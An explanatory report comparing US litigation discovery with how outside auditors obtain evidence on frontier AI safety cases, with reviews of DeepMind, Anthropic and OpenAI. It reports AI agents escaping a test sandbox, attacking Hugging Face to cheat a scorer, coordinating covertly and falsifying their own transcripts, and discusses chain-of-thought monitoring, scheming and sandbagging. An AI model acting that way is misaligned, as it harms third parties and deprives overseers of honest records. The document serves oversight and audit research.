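# How External Auditors Obtain Evidence on Frontier AI Safety Cases: Documents, Written Questions and Staff Testimony

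## Safety cases, outside auditors and the three ways of asking for evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have long written them, and the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems have begun to do the same. The developer makes the argument and holds nearly all the evidence for it, in its training records, its test results and what its staff know about how both were produced. An external auditor is a person or body outside the developer that checks its safety claims using non-public information, most of which has to come from the developer.

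Lawyers have long dealt with the same problem. Before a US civil lawsuit goes to trial, each side must give the other evidence, in a stage called discovery. Three discovery tools loosely resemble what auditors of AI companies now do when they ask for documents, send written questions and talk to staff. But almost all reviews of frontier developers so far have been voluntary and unsworn, so the legal terms more often describe a model for auditing than current practice.

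### What a safety case contains

Energy, petrochemical and transport companies used to show that a plant or vehicle was safe by following fixed design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to think through how their own systems might fail. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), safety cases grew out of that objection. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

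Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies the system and the conditions of use. The objectives define "safe enough", which in their illustrative sketch is a probability below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, show that the objectives are met. The evidence supports the claims and might include evaluation reports, the scripts that produced them and the findings of outside testers. The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and someone with authority, such as a board or a regulator, decides whether to go ahead. Some developers publish similar documents called "risk reports".

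Critics say that safety cases can create false assurance because an adequate case is so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the discussion of safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

### A claim that outsiders cannot check

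Suppose a safety case claims that the model's written reasoning was not trained to look harmless. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers run monitors that read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The text is useful to a monitor only if it was not itself a target of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (often another AI model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader reads the chain of thought and marks down suspicious passages, the model may learn to omit those passages but continue to misbehave.

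For a developer that relies on such monitors, the claim is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the safety case's conclusion would fail if the claim were false. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes the ability to monitor reasoning as an important layer of its safety strategy and says that it aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" directly on chains of thought. Whether the company kept to that aim depends on which text each grader received in each training run, and readers of the blog cannot look that up.

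Even well-informed outsiders have misjudged this point. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the safety research group Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for letting graders see the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview in around 8% of training episodes. Redwood also applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" at keeping its models' reasoning out of training, because those models seemed quite willing to write down an intent to misbehave and because Redwood had heard that people at OpenAI were working hard on the matter. OpenAI disclosed, apparently only afterwards, that graders had also seen the reasoning in some of its own runs, for models it had already released. It found this out with a new automated system.

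The accidental grading may have done little damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which offers evidence that the models' reasoning could still be used for monitoring. But before the automated check, an OpenAI employee could have assured an auditor in good faith that no grader had ever seen the reasoning, and the assurance would have been false. An auditor therefore needs to know both what the company believes and how it reached that belief.

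Published claims about AI models are often hard to verify. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* tested whether a reader could confirm each of 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 model makers, using the material released with it. Only 21% passed. The study is a proof of concept with its own scoring scheme, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the true figure would have to be much higher for public documents to seem sufficient.

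### Auditing claims and testing models

Several kinds of organisation do or could do this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research are specialist evaluators that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour that works against the developer's intentions. Transluce, a research lab, studies the quality of the tests themselves, among other things. Governments have their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) add the Big Four accounting firms, consultancies, security auditors and law firms as candidates, and suggest pairing an accounting firm with a specialist evaluator. They prefer the word "review" for voluntary checks because "audit" tends to imply a more formal process and a higher level of assurance. Other writers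 use "audit" for both voluntary checks and more formal ones.

The word "audit" also covers two different activities. In the narrow sense, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes, an auditor examines how a system behaves and needs no cooperation from the company that made it. In the broad sense, the auditor also examines the company itself and needs its help. Audits of frontier AI have mostly been narrow. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that third-party evaluators have typically tested versions of a model through an API, an interface that takes in prompts and returns outputs.

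Testing of this sort can show a good deal about what a model does, but it is less able to show how the model came to be that way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that tests limited to inputs and outputs cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed best practice. The claim about written reasoning is hard to test for the same reason, since it concerns the history of a training run. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* places such matters under "training design audits", separate from evaluations of the finished system.

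*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper says auditors should have access to staff interviews and governance records as well as model internals, in proportion to how much assurance the audit is meant to give.

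In practice the two activities depend on each other. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an automated review of the model's reasoning to help judge whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming on tests. That inference is only as reliable as the reasoning text. METR also gave OpenAI an assurance checklist of assumptions that testing could not check, for the developer to confirm or deny with short explanations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits the answers with raising METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading.

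### Discovery and its three instruments

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern discovery in US federal courts. A party may seek any material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, unless legal privilege protects it. Privilege is the right to withhold certain communications, mainly those with lawyers.

Written disclosure means handing over documents and records that already exist. A litigant serves a request describing the categories it wants, and the other side normally has 30 days to respond in writing. If the other side objects, it must say whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. For the claim about written reasoning, an auditor might request the configuration files of every grader, the logs of the training runs and any internal incident reports. These records are valuable largely because people made them for their own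 purposes, usually before any dispute arose. However, they contain only what somebody happened to record at the time.

An interrogatory is a written question that a party to a lawsuit must answer in writing under oath. Each side may ask 25 unless the court or the other side allows more. An officer or agent answers for a company and must give the information available to the whole company, which may require asking other employees. For example, an interrogatory could read, "State whether any grader used in training this model received its chain of thought, and in which runs." Lawyers usually help draft the answer, so it is carefully considered and seldom spontaneous. The auditor's equivalent is a questionnaire, which is not answered under oath.

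A deposition is live questioning of a witness under oath, recorded word for word, before trial. The federal rules set a default limit of ten depositions per side, each lasting at most one day of seven hours. A subpoena can compel witnesses who are not parties to the case to attend. A litigant can also name a company and a list of topics, and the company must then choose and prepare people to speak for it. The questioner hears each answer before choosing the next question, so if an engineer says that no grader saw the reasoning, the questioner can immediately ask how the engineer checked. The closest equivalent in an AI audit is a staff interview, which is neither under oath nor legally compelled.

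### A contract in place of a court

The biggest difference between a litigant and an auditor is what each can do when the company refuses a request for evidence. A litigant can ask the judge to compel an answer. If the company defies the order, the judge can make it pay costs, treat the disputed fact as proven against it or, in extreme cases, enter judgment for the other side. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury.

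An auditor usually works under a contract that the company helped to write. Brundage and colleagues note that developers typically grant non-public access through custom agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with a notice that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. OpenAI had given METR access to the model and its raw reasoning, plus updated answers to a METR questionnaire. If OpenAI had declined to answer a question, METR could have pressed for an answer, drawn a weaker conclusion or withdrawn. A few laws, including Illinois' SB 315, now require outside audits, but the reviews published so far depend mainly on the developers'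 consent.

An auditor may also be less motivated than an opposing lawyer to find flaws in a company's account, because the auditor may depend on the company for its fee or the next invitation. Brundage and colleagues therefore want financial ties to be disclosed and other ways of paying auditors to be tried.

Access by consent has some advantages that discovery seldom offers, chiefly speed. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks, METR and Redwood Research were working inside OpenAI's offices. A lawsuit might barely have got past its opening papers in that time. Their access was still limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes the only external investigation as the work of three researchers over six days, and Charnock and colleagues add that the team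 could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

Nobody appears to have developed a proposal for AI auditing modelled on discovery. The nearest legal analogy is in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which compares auditing to a statistical hypothesis test and the test's starting assumption to a legal presumption, so that whoever wants to overturn the presumption carries the burden of proof. This analogy concerns who must prove what, and hardly addresses how to obtain the proof. Charnock and colleagues come close to the three instruments without using the legal labels, listing documents, questionnaires and interviews among their options for gathering information, alongside direct access to a developer's infrastructure. The analogy with discovery breaks down at direct access, because some of the best evidence about an AI system comes from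 running it.

### Safety cases in late 2026

On 28 September 2026, days after pausing training of its most capable models over a security lapse, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, it said, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

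The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. One rule is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, which would turn this section's example claim into an engineering requirement. Another recommends tamper-proof storage for transcripts of what AI agents do, which would help any later investigator. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, names the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, who are all insiders. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the list of recommendations was well ahead of existing practice but doubted that completing all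 of it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which also says that a model must pass a safety review before it advances from research to internal use and then to release. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce will see safety case documentation. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. Its evidence will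 include records of training interventions and conversations with researchers. This is much closer to auditing a claim than anything an API allows. thezvi objects that the access falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, and that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every developer should prove that its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability limit. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open who would enforce this. They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help establish a common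 measure, but the scores come from the company's internal code, and third parties cannot verify them.

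## Obtaining the developer's documents

Outsiders could check perplexity scores like OpenAI's if the company gave them the code and test records behind the numbers. Much of the evidence for a safety case is also in internal company records, and an auditor has to identify the relevant ones, get them, and make sure nothing important is missing. US litigators do this under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets one party require another to produce documents and electronic records, or to let the requesting side inspect, copy, test or sample them. Most of the steps carry over to voluntary audits.

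### From preservation to the log of withheld material

Routine deletion may destroy evidence before the auditor arrives, so the auditor's contract needs to require the developer to keep relevant records. This duty should take effect early, for example when the developer starts a training run that a safety case will cover or detects an incident. Similarly, in US litigation the duty to keep relevant material can begin before anyone files a suit, according to a committee note on the rules from the Federal Judicial Center.

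A litigant requesting documents must "describe with reasonable particularity" what it wants, and an article on JD Supra blames badly drafted requests for many later disputes. If an auditor asks for "all documents about the safety of the model", the developer may refuse or send more than the auditor can review. A good request would be for "the configuration of every grader in the final training run, and the log of the text each grader received". However, only an insider knows which logs exist, so a sensible first request might be for an inventory of the relevant datasets, logs and reports, with the name of the team that keeps each.

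The company then has to answer. According to the law firm Troutman (2017), since 2015 a party that objects to a request has had to state specific objections, and a party that agrees has had to say when it will produce the material, with start and end dates if it delivers in batches. Auditors could write both duties into their contracts. The dates matter because material can arrive late. On its first visit to OpenAI, in July 2026, METR received one of its two main datasets late on the last day.

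In both litigation and audits, the company's own staff collect the documents. They choose the search terms, the date range and the places to look, so an auditor should ask for those details as well as the results. The format also matters, because an auditor can work with a thousand transcripts in searchable files but can hardly use them as page images. Another JD Supra article explains that a litigant must supply electronic records as it ordinarily keeps them or in a reasonably usable form, unless the request specifies a format.

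Before the handover, the company's lawyers remove privileged material. They are cautious because disclosing a document can waive the privilege. Federal courts can issue a "non-waiver" order that lets a party hand over a document without giving up the privilege, and Berman (2026) writes in *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* that recent rule changes encourage these orders. An auditor cannot offer this protection, so a company that shares documents voluntarily takes on several legal risks, including loss of privilege. Litigants usually hand over trade secrets under a court order that restricts who may read them, and auditors can use non-disclosure agreements for the same purpose.

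Finally, the company accounts for what it held back. In litigation, a party that withholds privileged material must describe it in a way that "allows other parties to assess the claim", according to the rule quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note*. Most parties do this with a privilege log, which lists each withheld item and the reason for withholding it. The rules do not strictly require a log, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025). Amendments that the Supreme Court (2025) ordered to take effect on 1 December 2025 require the parties to discuss, at the start of discovery, how and when they will describe what they withhold, because a log that arrives just before the deadline leaves no time to challenge it.

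The log may be the most useful part of the procedure for auditors. A developer can have good reasons to withhold a document, but auditors can lower their confidence to account for the missing document only if they know it exists.

### Inspection under supervision

Some records are too sensitive or too large to copy. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California over its use of their books agreed with the company on a protocol for inspecting its training data. Their lawyers and experts could examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and leave phones and cameras outside, and they could take notes but not copy the data.

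The New York Times, which brought its own copyright suit in New York, searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines (simulated computers) that the company provided. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results stored on one of the machines, but said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI recovered much of the material without its folder structure and file names, and the lawyers said they had to redo a good deal of work. OpenAI disputed this account and blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested.

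Supervised inspection lets outsiders see material that a company would never allow off its premises, but they have to work on the company's equipment. An auditor should therefore have an agreed way to keep its own queries and results safe from accidental loss and interference. METR's researchers worked under a similar arrangement at OpenAI. They analysed the records on the premises, and OpenAI afterwards sent their partly written draft and some supporting material to their outside accounts.

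### Which records to ask for

Different records settle different questions, and a request should follow from the claim that the auditor wants to check.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted safety case or risk report | The full argument, and whether the public version leaves out anything that matters to the conclusion | Whether the evidence behind the summary is sound |
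| Internal dissenting reviews | That staff raised a particular objection before the decision | Objections that staff kept to themselves |
| Evaluation transcripts | What the model did in each test, and whether the published figures describe it fairly | How the model behaves when it does not suspect a test |
| Incident logs | What the company knew about a failure, and by what date | Failures that nobody noticed |
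| Decision records | Who approved a training run or release, and on what information | Reasons that people gave only in conversation |

Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that no grader saw the model's chain of thought. The risk report would contain the claim, and a decision record might show that a manager relied on it, but neither would prove it. Grader configuration files are better evidence, though they only show what the engineers intended. The best evidence is the text the graders received, because software recorded it automatically. There is far too much of it to read, so the auditor would need to run a search across it. METR now asks for similar access. Its list of what investigators need, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, includes complete transcripts and the ability to run AI classifiers over training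 data.

The three reviews that follow differ mainly in how many of these records the reviewers obtained.

### Google DeepMind: the published case alone

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests on proxy tasks indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

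*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the case for about one day a week over three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. All their other information came from public documents. The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which involves breaking the case into claims, arguments and evidence and then looking for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt any step. They also worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur and wrote counter-cases arguing for the opposite conclusion.

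The reviewers found problems in DeepMind's paper. It did not define "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also disputed the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind had used to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth. One of their counterexamples was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024 without anyone hiding anything. Their other example, a bad software deployment that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker, at least by their own definition, because the loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. DeepMind had labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found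 neither a formal threat model nor a worked example in the paper.

Much criticism needs no access, because anyone who can read an argument can see a flaw in its logic. But Barrett and colleagues could not find out whether a gap in the paper was also a gap in DeepMind's work. They did not know whether the "model" in the safety case included the tools and memory around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a research team or to all of Google, with some 185,000 employees. They had no hazard analysis or risk assessment and could not tell whether any existed. Nor did they know whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it purely as research, which a single record of the decision might have settled.

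They recommend, in effect, that reviewers request a description of the system and the setting it will run in, the hazard and risk analyses, and a statement of how long the case remains valid. They particularly stress the last because developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities that the safety case relies on the system lacking.

### Anthropic: redacted passages and an internal critique

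On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a draft of its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 for review. A small METR team discussed the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the non-public material consisted of five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of a critical review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and answers to more than two dozen written questions. METR lists no raw evaluation transcripts or training logs.

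For each claim in the report, METR judged whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning held up, and whether METR agreed. It accepted the overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. Anthropic's tests might have missed misalignment because the model could often recognise a test, and the report gave little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided. Part of METR's confidence came from outside the documents. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

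Anthropic also revised the report in response to METR's comments, and METR then dropped two objections it had classed as significant and six it had classed as minor.

Because METR read the passages Anthropic had cut, it could judge whether the cuts mattered, which ordinary readers cannot do. It considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason for each cut was accurate, whether the cut fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text was relevant to any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had attributed four of the five cuts to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR had minor objections to some of these labels and thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Overall, it found that publishing the passages would not have helped the public understand the risk much better.

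Judgements like these make redaction easier to accept, but they cover only what the auditor saw. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to omit from the report various facts that Anthropic had shared in private correspondence. Readers also still have to trust METR, which was bound by a non-disclosure agreement and could not have published the review if Anthropic had objected.

### OpenAI: 1,300 transcripts and a message board

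The investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is the only one of the three in which outsiders worked mainly from raw records. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

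The three investigators' evidence consisted of a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The transcripts recorded individual agents' actions and chains of thought. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

A company's selection of documents can mislead investigators, as the transcripts from OpenAI illustrate. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 others. On the second visit, they learned that OpenAI had assembled the collection by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. That is a reasonable way to find the worst behaviour, but investigators cannot tell from the results how much is missing.

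To measure the gap in their transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

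METR had proposed a broader collection of transcripts before the second visit. OpenAI had declined, saying that it would take substantial extra time, and METR had accepted this on the condition that it could describe the limitation in its report. After both sides had estimated how much was missing, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts. It had chosen these by a simple search for agents that had used the board, which was close to the method METR had outlined. The final collection held about 1,300. When the investigators repeated their test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six of the other seven. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

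METR's only leverage was its willingness to report the gap publicly. That was enough here, but may not be with a company that is less concerned about such a caveat.

The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed a different result from the one a command had produced. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every instance they saw was a small and obvious test. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. They also could not fully vouch for the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over a system it ran on. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any way that mattered. Even so, auditors of AI systems have to consider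 whether the system under investigation has edited the files, which litigants seldom have to worry about with the subject of their inquiry.

OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July but says that virtually all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. Either way, the investigators could not examine the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. They also could not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern or how good OpenAI's own investigation was, which may be more important questions for a safety case.

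METR went further in handling redactions than it had with Anthropic. Its private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with brackets. METR also stated in a single sentence at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Other auditors could easily include such a sentence, and readers could take a missing or weakened one as a warning.

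### Using AI to read the records

The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). This was too much for them to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched the full collection twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive or warn humans. They rated each example on a five-point scale and wrote up the most notable ones. The investigators read selected passages themselves.

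Lawyers have used software to sort large document collections for more than a decade, and they commonly check it by sampling the documents it set aside. That software only ranks documents, whereas METR's agents also interpreted them, and METR acknowledges that this sometimes went badly. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified records entirely, and a later sweep designed to find them still missed several known cases. The agents also tended to side with whichever agent they were reading about. When one agent described malicious code that another had submitted under an innocent label, it did not make clear that the submission was deceptive.

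Using GPT-5.6 Sol to help with the investigation also created a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on it. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Their agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of what several of the sweeps returned. An auditor who uses a model to summarize evidence can therefore end up with more summaries than they can read.

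The most trustworthy findings are those the investigators could test independently. For example, they reconstructed when agents had acted, then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found that their estimates were within a few minutes. The message-tracing test is another such check. The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive humans has weaker support, because it depends on a model having recognised deception whenever it occurred.

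Developers that use AI to check their own records also risk letting one model's blind spot or bias decide the outcome. Anthropic used AI to scan the environments in which it trained Opus 4.6 for incentives to seek power. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for reviews this important, ideally with people verifying the results.

### Omissions and unwritten facts

An auditor with enough time and computing power can review almost any quantity of records, and can often detect a skewed selection by sampling. Omissions within a document are harder to detect. Anthropic's published evidence on Opus 4.6 included its score on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower than the published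 score. Nobody could have learned this from the report. The disclosure made the model look slightly less worrying, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

Some facts are missing from a developer's files because nobody knew them. OpenAI, for example, accidentally graded chains of thought without its staff realizing it. More staff documents from before the discovery would only have made the mistaken belief that this wasn't happening look better supported. Auditors can look for such facts in machine-generated records, as OpenAI eventually did.

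Other facts are known to somebody but never written down. In its risk report, Anthropic based its judgement of Opus 4.6's research ability mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared the report with Anthropic's system card for the model and found that five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Three had thought such a replacement likely, and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misread the question the first time or felt some pressure to conform. Neither document described the follow-up in enough detail for METR to tell which explanation was right.

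## Putting written questions to the company

If someone at a company knows a fact that nobody has written down, the simplest way for an auditor to get it is to ask in writing. Unlike a request for documents, a written question makes the company produce a new statement, which somebody has to research and approve. The auditor can therefore ask for a statement that something did not happen ("no grader saw the reasoning") or for a total across several teams, neither of which is likely to be in an existing document. The drawback is that the company has time to choose its words.

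### How interrogatories work

In US federal lawsuits, Rule 33 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets a default limit of 25 interrogatories. Separate subparts count towards the limit, so combining several subjects in one question does not avoid it. However, a committee note on the rule says that a question about a particular type of communication counts as one, even if it asks separately for the time, place, people present and contents.

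The company normally has 30 days to respond, and it must answer each question separately and fully. The person answering on its behalf signs the answers, and the objecting lawyer signs any objections. Each objection must state specific grounds, and the company usually loses the right to raise any ground it leaves out. If it objects to only part of a question, it must still answer the rest.

A company may point to its records instead of answering only if finding the answer there would be about as much work for the questioner as for the company, and only if it says exactly which records to look at. The committee spelled out the second condition in 1980, after hearing that some parties had directed their opponents to a mass of business records. An AI developer that told an auditor to look in its training logs would often fail the first condition, because its own engineers know the logs far better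 than any outsider.

Rule 26(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to correct an answer in good time once it learns that the answer is materially incomplete or incorrect, unless the other side already has the correct information. A party seldom loses its case by correcting an answer. According to a committee note to the rules, an answer does not ordinarily limit what the party can prove later, and the questioner is not entitled to assume that it will never change. Auditors would be sensible to copy this arrangement, because a company that expects to be punished for every correction has a reason to leave its mistakes uncorrected.

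Interrogatories have a poor reputation among lawyers. A survey that the rules committee cited in 1970 found that half of litigants used depositions and only about a third used interrogatories, yet interrogatories accounted for about 65% of the objections and depositions for 26%. The usual complaint is that lawyers draft the answers to give away as little as possible. *An Expense out of Control* (Luria and Clabby, 2005) describes lawyers meeting stock questions with stock objections such as "vague" and "unduly burdensome". It cites advice from US Army lawyers that answers should be accurate and complete. The same advice says that whoever writes them should be in "a defensive frame of mind" and think about how each word could be used at trial, which can produce answers that are true but almost useless.

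Even so, Luria and Clabby think that interrogatories work well for finding out what the other side contends, getting technical or statistical data, and learning who knows about a subject. A lawyer can rarely answer a technical question alone and has to ask the client. This is encouraging for auditors of AI developers, who mostly want technical information and could use a list of knowledgeable people to decide whom to interview. Luria and Clabby propose either a standard set of questions for each area of law, with privilege as the only permitted objection, or abolishing interrogatories altogether.

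### The letter that financial auditors require

Financial auditing has its own version of the written answer, the management representation letter. Near the end of an audit, senior managers sign a letter to the auditor accepting responsibility for the accounts. They also confirm that they have given the auditor all the relevant information and access, that the accounts include every transaction, and that they have disclosed any fraud they know of. The auditor usually drafts the letter, so the managers have to accept or dispute the auditor's wording.

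International auditing standards require the letter, but the auditor cannot rely on it alone for any of the matters it covers. If the managers refuse to confirm that they have met their basic responsibilities, the auditor must decline to give any opinion on the accounts. Managers sign the letter as close as possible to the date of the auditor's report, so that the letter covers whatever they learned during the audit.

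AI auditing has adopted little from financial auditing beyond having the auditor draft the statements, as METR does for its assurance checklist. No professional standard requires METR to withhold its conclusion if a developer leaves an item blank, and METR does not name an officer who signed the answers in its published account of the Anthropic review. It would be easy to add an attestation by a named executive, who would then have good reason to ask colleagues how they knew their answers were correct.

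### METR's assurance checklist

OpenAI's answers to the GPT-5 checklist supported METR's own tests. Later in 2025, METR used a similar checklist to review Anthropic's argument, made in a pilot report, that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a draft of the report on 20 August, and METR asked for a completed checklist near the start of its review.

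Three general claims recurred in Anthropic's case. The first was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. The second was that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks. The third was that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one interaction to the next. METR wanted to take certain things for granted when it judged these claims, so it gave Anthropic a checklist of ten items and asked whether it could confirm each item, with a brief explanation. This table paraphrases six of the items and adds the assumption each one protects.

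| Statement for Anthropic to confirm | Assumption it protects | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| No training silently reduced the model's abilities in autonomous work or AI research | A low test score means that the model lacks the ability | Further training might bring the ability back |
| METR knows of every surprising feature that affects dangerous abilities, such as a scratchpad shared between many copies | The system METR assessed is the system in use | Copies might coordinate in ways that METR never considered |
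| The model does not do especially large amounts of computation between one visible token and the next | Complex reasoning has to appear in the text | The model could plan without writing anything down |
| Training did not directly penalise reasoning about deception or reward reasoning that humans approved of | The written reasoning is candid | An innocent chain of thought would prove little |
| Nobody saw the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and monitoring should have caught it | The model tried its best in tests | Test scores would understate its abilities |
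| METR's access is good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company | METR's own results are close to the model's upper limit | Anthropic's staff might be using a much stronger system |

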